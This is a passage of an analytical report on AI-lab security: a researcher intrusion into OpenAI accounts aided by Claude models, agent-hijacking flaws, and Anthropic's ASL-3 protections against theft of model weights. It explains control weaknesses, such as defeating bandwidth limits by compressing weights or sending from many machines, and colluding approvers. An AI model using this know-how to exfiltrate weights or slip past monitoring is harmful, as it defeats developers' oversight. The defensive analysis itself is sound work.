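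Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to help develop the attack on the forum. Claude Opus 4.8 helped find the first flaw but couldn't produce a reliable attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and the researchers had a working attack by the next morning. The whole intrusion took "less than 72 hours", according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Trent points out that people chose the target and found the weakness in OpenAI's sign-on, so the model did only part of the work. That part was still important because companies often leave a known flaw on a minor server unfixed for weeks, assuming few attackers have the skill to use it.

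### Whether models or weights were within reach

Bradbury and 李 describe access to accounts and code. Neither says whether the employees' accounts also gave access to unreleased models, or whether the researchers could have reached any weights. The statements they report from Hacktron and OpenAI don't settle either question.

An unreleased model is the more plausible of the two. If OpenAI lets employees try new models in their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, an intruder in one of those accounts could have used them too. If staff have to use a separate internal system, the intruder would have needed separate access to that system. OpenAI could tell from its permission records which models each affected account could use.

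Weights are less likely to have been in the repository. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and companies normally keep files that large in separate storage with its own permissions. Access to the code could still have helped a thief find that storage, or a credential for it left in a file.

An earlier incident shows that this last possibility is realistic. In May, OpenAI disclosed that malware had infected two employees' devices through a compromised programming tool. The Hacker News reports that the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI said the attack had not compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property. An intruder who copies no valuable code may still find credentials in a repository that give access to other systems,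 much as strangers could use the xAI staff key on GitHub.

### The cost and the bounty

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI tokens, according to Trent. That figure covers a campaign against software with related flaws at several companies, including Slack and Meta, so the OpenAI part presumably cost less. It excludes the time of three skilled researchers, which would probably have cost far more.

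On 1 September OpenAI paid Hacktron a bounty of $6,500. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", since testing the forum was outside its bounty programme. The Hacker News reported later that month that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw. The payment is still good evidence that the flaw was real and was OpenAI's, because most of the other evidence is Hacktron's own account.

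The sum was small by the programme's own standards. OpenAI had set its top award at $100,000 in March 2025 (eWeek, 2025, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). In November 2026 it made exceptional critical findings eligible for up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Trent relays Theo Jaffee's argument that someone who wanted to copy OpenAI's code would have paid vastly more for the same access.

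That is surely true, but a company can't hope to outbid a foreign intelligence service, and most researchers who report flaws would never sell to one. What the programme excludes may matter more than how much it pays. Honest researchers have less reason to examine a forum if the company won't pay for flaws in it, but an attacker will try any service that might give access to other systems. OpenAI understandably excluded software it didn't write, but it could still have invited researchers to test what an attacker could reach from a compromised forum.

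### Separate identity domains

Breaking into a low-value service should not be enough to log in to a high-value one. OpenAI could reasonably spend less on protecting a help forum than on protecting its source code, but only if control of the forum didn't also give access to the code.

Hacktron stressed that the second flaw was unrelated to Discourse. According to Trent, an intruder could have done the same from any other service that used the same sign-on path, so repairing only the forum would have left the main problem unfixed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company connects 40 services in this way, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A company that connects many minor services should expect to lose control of one eventually.

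One remedy is to use separate identity domains, which are groups of systems that don't accept each other's logins. The public forum would have its own accounts, and the internal code store would accept only logins from the staff identity service. Employees would answer forum questions from public accounts that aren't linked to their work accounts. An intruder on the forum could then impersonate an employee there, but would have no login that worked on the internal systems.

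Trent recommends this separation. It is somewhat less convenient for employees, and the company has to run two identity services. It also fails if employees undo it, for instance by linking an internal code repository to the personal ChatGPT account they use on the forum.

A company can keep one identity service and still limit each token to one application. A token issued for the forum should identify the user only to the forum, and the code store should reject it even though its signature is genuine. This is less disruptive than running two services, but every application has to check tokens correctly. OpenAI has not explained its flaw, so it is unclear whether such a check was missing or failed.

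On 6 November, OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the security of OpenAI's connections to third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

### Device checks and fresh logins

Hacktron might still have got in if the login had been stronger. Trent writes that the takeover required no action from anyone who had already signed in to the forum, so there was no fake website for a hardware key to protect against. The company also needs checks after login.

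With a device check, a server accepts a staff account only from a computer the company manages. The computer can prove which machine it is with a private key held in a security chip, just as a passkey proves who is logging in. If the server requires this proof again during the session, a thief can't use a stolen token on another computer.

Tying login tokens to one machine would help with more than flaws in single sign-on. In June, The Hacker News reported that a tool for using Codex remotely, with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had been sending its users' login tokens to an attacker for about a month. Those tokens would have been of little use to the attacker if each had worked only on its user's machine.

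The company needs to run its device check on a person's computer when they open Codex. When Codex works in the cloud, its requests to GitHub can come from OpenAI's own servers no matter who is giving the instructions, so a check on those requests would find nothing unusual. A device check would not have stopped the malicious software in May, because that software was running on employees' own machines.

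A fresh login makes the user prove their identity again before doing something sensitive, even if they logged in that morning. A company might require it before an employee opens an unreleased model or connects an AI agent to internal code. If the employee has to touch a hardware key, an intruder who has taken over the session but doesn't have the key is blocked. The check gives no protection if the sensitive system accepts the user's existing login from the sign-on service.

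Employees would soon tire of touching a key every few minutes, and an agent working overnight can't do it. A reasonable compromise would be for the employee to approve each task at the start, for named repositories and a limited time. An intruder could still misuse a task that was already running, but couldn't start a new one.

### Limited staff permissions

Narrow permissions limit the damage when every other check fails. In the May incident, the attackers reached only repositories that the two employees whose devices were infected could already use. They would have reached far more if either employee had had access to everything.

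Limiting access to code can be awkward. Trent describes the repository that Hacktron reached as a monorepo, a large repository that holds many projects. Developers like monorepos because they can change several related programs together, but GitHub generally grants read access to a whole repository. The company would have to move sensitive code to a separate repository to keep it from an employee, or from an intruder using that employee's account.

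Models are easier to separate, because a permission list like the hypothetical company's can leave out most employees. Someone who answers customers' billing questions, for example, doesn't need an unreleased model.

AI agents need limits of their own, because an agent that acts for an employee often has all of that employee's access. For example, the security company Zenity Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT's tools for building workplace agents. According to The Hacker News, an employee who clicked a malicious link could unknowingly create an agent that an attacker controlled. The agent would have the employee's access, with its approval steps switched off. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June.

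李 advises companies to treat an agent's credentials almost as carefully as an administrator's. A company could, for example, let Codex read only the code its task requires and propose changes in only one project. The employee could keep broader access, but an intruder who took over the Codex account would not get that access through the agent.

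## How Anthropic's ASL-3 standard protects model weights

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), partly to prevent the theft of model weights. OpenAI could shut out Hacktron's researchers by repairing its login system, but a developer can't shut out a thief who has copied a model's weights, because the developer's filters, logs and account controls don't apply to the copy.

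### What a stolen copy is worth

Anthropic described April's unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in an August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if someone had stolen the weights.

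ASL-3 mainly addresses Anthropic's concern that someone with basic scientific training could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) argues that such a project takes a long time and requires repeated help, so a trick that gets one answer past the filters is of limited use. Someone who stole the model, however, could keep getting answers for as long as they ran it.

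The thief would also need many expensive AI chips to run a model this large. Anthropic describes its weights as several terabytes in size. A criminal gang might prefer to sell the files, perhaps to a buyer with more money and skill.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is that summarizes Anthropic's report, relays the concern that better security elsewhere can make the weights a more attractive target. As companies check customers more carefully, store more prompts and make distillation harder, the other ways to use a model without safeguards become more difficult. An attacker who would once have opened a few false accounts then has more reason to try to steal the weights.

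### Which attackers the standard covers

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the protections, but its tests could not rule out that it did. One half of ASL-3 deals with misuse through Anthropic's products, mostly with classifiers. The other half deals with theft and is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

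The standard covers most attackers, which Anthropic defines as politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and government hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes governments that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have comparable resources and can build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about.

Among employees, the ASL-3 standard covers theft only by "basic" insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider. The standard doesn't cover theft by these insiders, although they are best placed to take the weights.

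Anthropic widened this exclusion in the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the weapons scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It adds that only a few employees could steal the weights.

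This is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy private, as a foreign intelligence service probably would. It is less convincing if an employee posts the files online, since anyone with enough computers could then run the model. Anthropic may consider that unlikely, but limiting how many employees could do it doesn't reduce the harm if one of them does.

The same controls also apply to attackers the ASL-3 standard excludes. For example, the approval rule described below applies to exactly the employees whom the standard excludes. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would be enough to stop these attackers.

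### How a theft might proceed

Suppose a criminal group starts by targeting an Anthropic employee's laptop. It sends the employee to a fake login page, but the employee signs in with a hardware key, which doesn't work on the wrong site. The group then tries to install malware, but Anthropic's laptops run only programs on an approved list, a control called binary allowlisting. Anthropic says this stops less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker might still be able to misuse a program already on the list.

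If the group obtains a valid login token, it can't just use it from its own computers. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights. Anthropic's servers also block sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, and privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour.

The group therefore has to work through the employee's own machine, and the employee may not be able to open the weights. Anyone who needs access to the weights must touch a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic calls this two-party control.

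Because a second person must approve access, one stolen account is no longer enough to reach the weights. How much more protection this adds depends on the approver. Someone who has seen twenty other sensible requests that day may well approve one that comes from a colleague's account and gives a sensible reason. Two dishonest employees could also approve each other's requests. Anthropic has withheld some details of the system from the public version of its report.

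Attackers could try to change the software that handles the weights so that it copies them without anyone asking for access. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to this code, assigns particular teams to the most important parts, and has programmers sign their changes cryptographically. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. A signature shows whose key was used to sign a change, but a reviewer still has to notice if the change is harmful.

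Anthropic collects security logs in one place and uses automated systems to look for unusual activity. Anthropic (2026) also includes plans from October 2024 to plant fake model weights on its systems as traps. No employee has a reason to open these files, so an alert that someone has opened one is far more likely to mean an intruder than an alert about a large download.

These were among more than 100 new controls. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs, just above the bottom of its 5–10% target. It also listed remaining work, including reducing exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them. A rule that only approved devices may connect gives much less protection if a few old systems are exempt.

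### Limiting outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, which makes the weights harder to steal, even for someone with permission to read them. It calls this egress bandwidth control. Most of Anthropic's other controls are standard at security-conscious companies, but it described this one as more experimental.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the limit is 10 megabits per second. Copying them would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Without the limit, a connection of one gigabit per second would copy them in about 2.2 hours.

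The delay gives the security team time to notice the transfer. If the team cuts the connection after two days, the thief has about 216 gigabytes, or 22% of the file. A model missing most of its weights won't run properly, so the thief has gained little. If nobody notices for ten days, the thief has the whole file, so the limit works only together with monitoring.

The thief can copy the model faster by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the file a quarter of the size, so the copying takes just over two days instead of nine, though the model loses some quality. A limit on each machine is also weaker than a limit on the whole system, because a thief who can send different parts of the file from 20 machines at once needs about 11 hours to copy the full-size file.

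The limit is harder to set because it has to leave room for legitimate traffic. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes, so 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300 such answers every second. That is plenty for a small research system, but a service with millions of users needs more, and a thief could hide the weights in the service's ordinary traffic. In 2025, Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed.

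Some thefts don't require a large network transfer. A person could walk out with a disk. A 10-megabyte file of research code would leave in eight seconds at the same limit, and a password would take no noticeable time. An intruder who only wants to question the model only has to take out the answers.

### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 and has promised to keep protections at least as strong, but it no longer uses the sequence of safety levels to decide what to do next. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

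The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, so it now wants developers to make a strong argument that their security is good enough against particular attackers.

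The argument about competitors has some force in deciding whether to build a model. It is weaker for weight security, because better security on Anthropic's servers reduces the risk from Anthropic's models whatever anyone else does. The main drawbacks are the expense and slower research. Anthropic would presumably reply that slower research would cause it to fall behind.

Anthropic has tightened its security in practice since April 2026, when it began putting a company-wide security effort ahead of other work, including research, because it thought Mythos-class models would attract well-resourced attackers. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. By the end of August, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless it was approved in advance, whereas a limit on outgoing data only slows transfers. The company had also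 cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

One of Anthropic's longer-term goals is the most secure option, keeping weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, according to its safety roadmap, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the prototypes' physical security.

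Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This guards against tampering more than theft. For instance, the check should reveal if an intruder replaced a model with an altered one.

The roadmap sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. Anthropic will count the target as met if it achieves "a strong majority" of a list that it publishes only in outline. Anthropic says on the same page that its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on those dates, models with this ability could arrive several months before the security target.

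The August risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable government hackers from the threats ASL-3 covers. According to ai.rud.is, it said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet withstand such hackers. The report lists ten controls, but the public version omits caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. Publishing those caveats could help attackers, but readers can't judge how strong the system is without them.

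### RAND's five levels

Companies often describe weight security on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading government hacking agencies |
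| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale. The standard covers attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3, except that it excludes insiders who can access the weights.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 before models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. For its own models with that ability, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. ASL-3 doesn't cover attacks by the government agencies that SL4 is supposed to stop, so Anthropic could keep its promise and still fall short of its recommendation.

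Other developers set different security targets in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale and recommended about SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April framework used its own labels and required "High" security for models with High capability. xAI said it aimed to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing Grok. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may no longer apply.

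Outsiders can learn from a target on RAND's scale which attackers the company has in mind, but not whether it has reached that level, because nobody can easily test a developer against a real intelligence agency.

### Whether outsiders can check the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18% overall and 21% in the category that includes filters, security against theft and other safeguards.

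They blame much of this on vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell afterwards whether they had kept their word. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

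The scores need careful interpretation because aviation has had decades to develop its rules, and because the study scored what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Companies could still have avoided low scores, since one that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the new version makes some promises harder to check. An auditor could establish whether two people approved every request for weights last month, but whether Anthropic has made "a strong argument" depends on who judges it. Anthropic tries to make up for this by publishing a risk report every three to six months and recording changes to the policy. It requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research and omits information essential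 for judging the risk, although the trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at any time.

### Weights on cloud providers' machines

Anthropic can't protect all its weights by itself. In February it was offering its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model in accounts that Anthropic can't access. The limits on Anthropic's own network would not slow down someone copying weights from those accounts.

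ASL-3 requires outside partners to have equivalent security, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone gets access to deploy a model. Large cloud companies have long experience with these controls and may well be better at some of them than a young AI company. But because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, each provider adds risk through its own employees and mistakes.

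The number of places is also growing. According to ai.rud.is, the August report acknowledged that new computing capacity was coming from providers with uneven security. Anthropic is also building its own data centres, and in October it added physical security at those sites to its roadmap. Having its own sites gives Anthropic more control over who can touch the machines, but also makes it responsible for the guards, locks and repairs that a cloud provider would otherwise handle.

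Encryption can reduce how much a developer has to trust the people who run the machines. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or while they travel between computers. But the computer has to decrypt them to answer a prompt, and an administrator with enough access might then copy them from memory.

Confidential computing tries to close that gap with special hardware. The processor sets aside a protected area that the computer's other software and its administrators cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the processor signs a statement identifying the program running in that area. The developer's key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the program is the approved one. The weights stay encrypted everywhere outside the protected area.

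With this arrangement, a cloud employee who copied the disk would get nothing useful. The weights could still leak if the approved program had a flaw, the developer's key server released the key to the wrong machine, or an attacker found a weakness in the chip. The arrangement also does not stop unauthorised prompts, because the protected program answers any request that passes the access checks. The ten controls that Anthropic listed in February do not include confidential computing.

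### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The law doesn't prescribe particular controls or a RAND level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its security chapter, signatories should state which attackers they intend to withstand, including outside non-state groups and insiders. The chapter also lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, keeping a record of every place that holds them, and using confidential computing where appropriate. A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same aims.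 ASL-3 does not fully match the chapter's coverage of insiders, because it excludes those with the most access.

One document can cover both sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. It draws mainly on the European code and partly on the California law, though METR warns that the example may not fully comply.

The two differ more on reporting. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights or their theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and the developer then normally has 15 days to report it to the state. Under the European code, developers should send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights.

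Neither set of rules specifically requires a report when someone merely sends prompts without permission. In California, the company would have to report this only if it led to one of the harms or other incidents defined in the law. In Europe, the company would have to decide whether the access was a serious breach. A criminal group using Mythos Preview for two weeks to look for software flaws probably should qualify. A few contractors building websites with it might not.

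SB 53 might still apply in another way, because California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a framework promised that contractors could reach only the models assigned to them, an incident like the one in April might count as a violation, although it is legally unclear what counts. A company that made no such promise could not be fined for breaking it, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer the vague wording that the study criticises.
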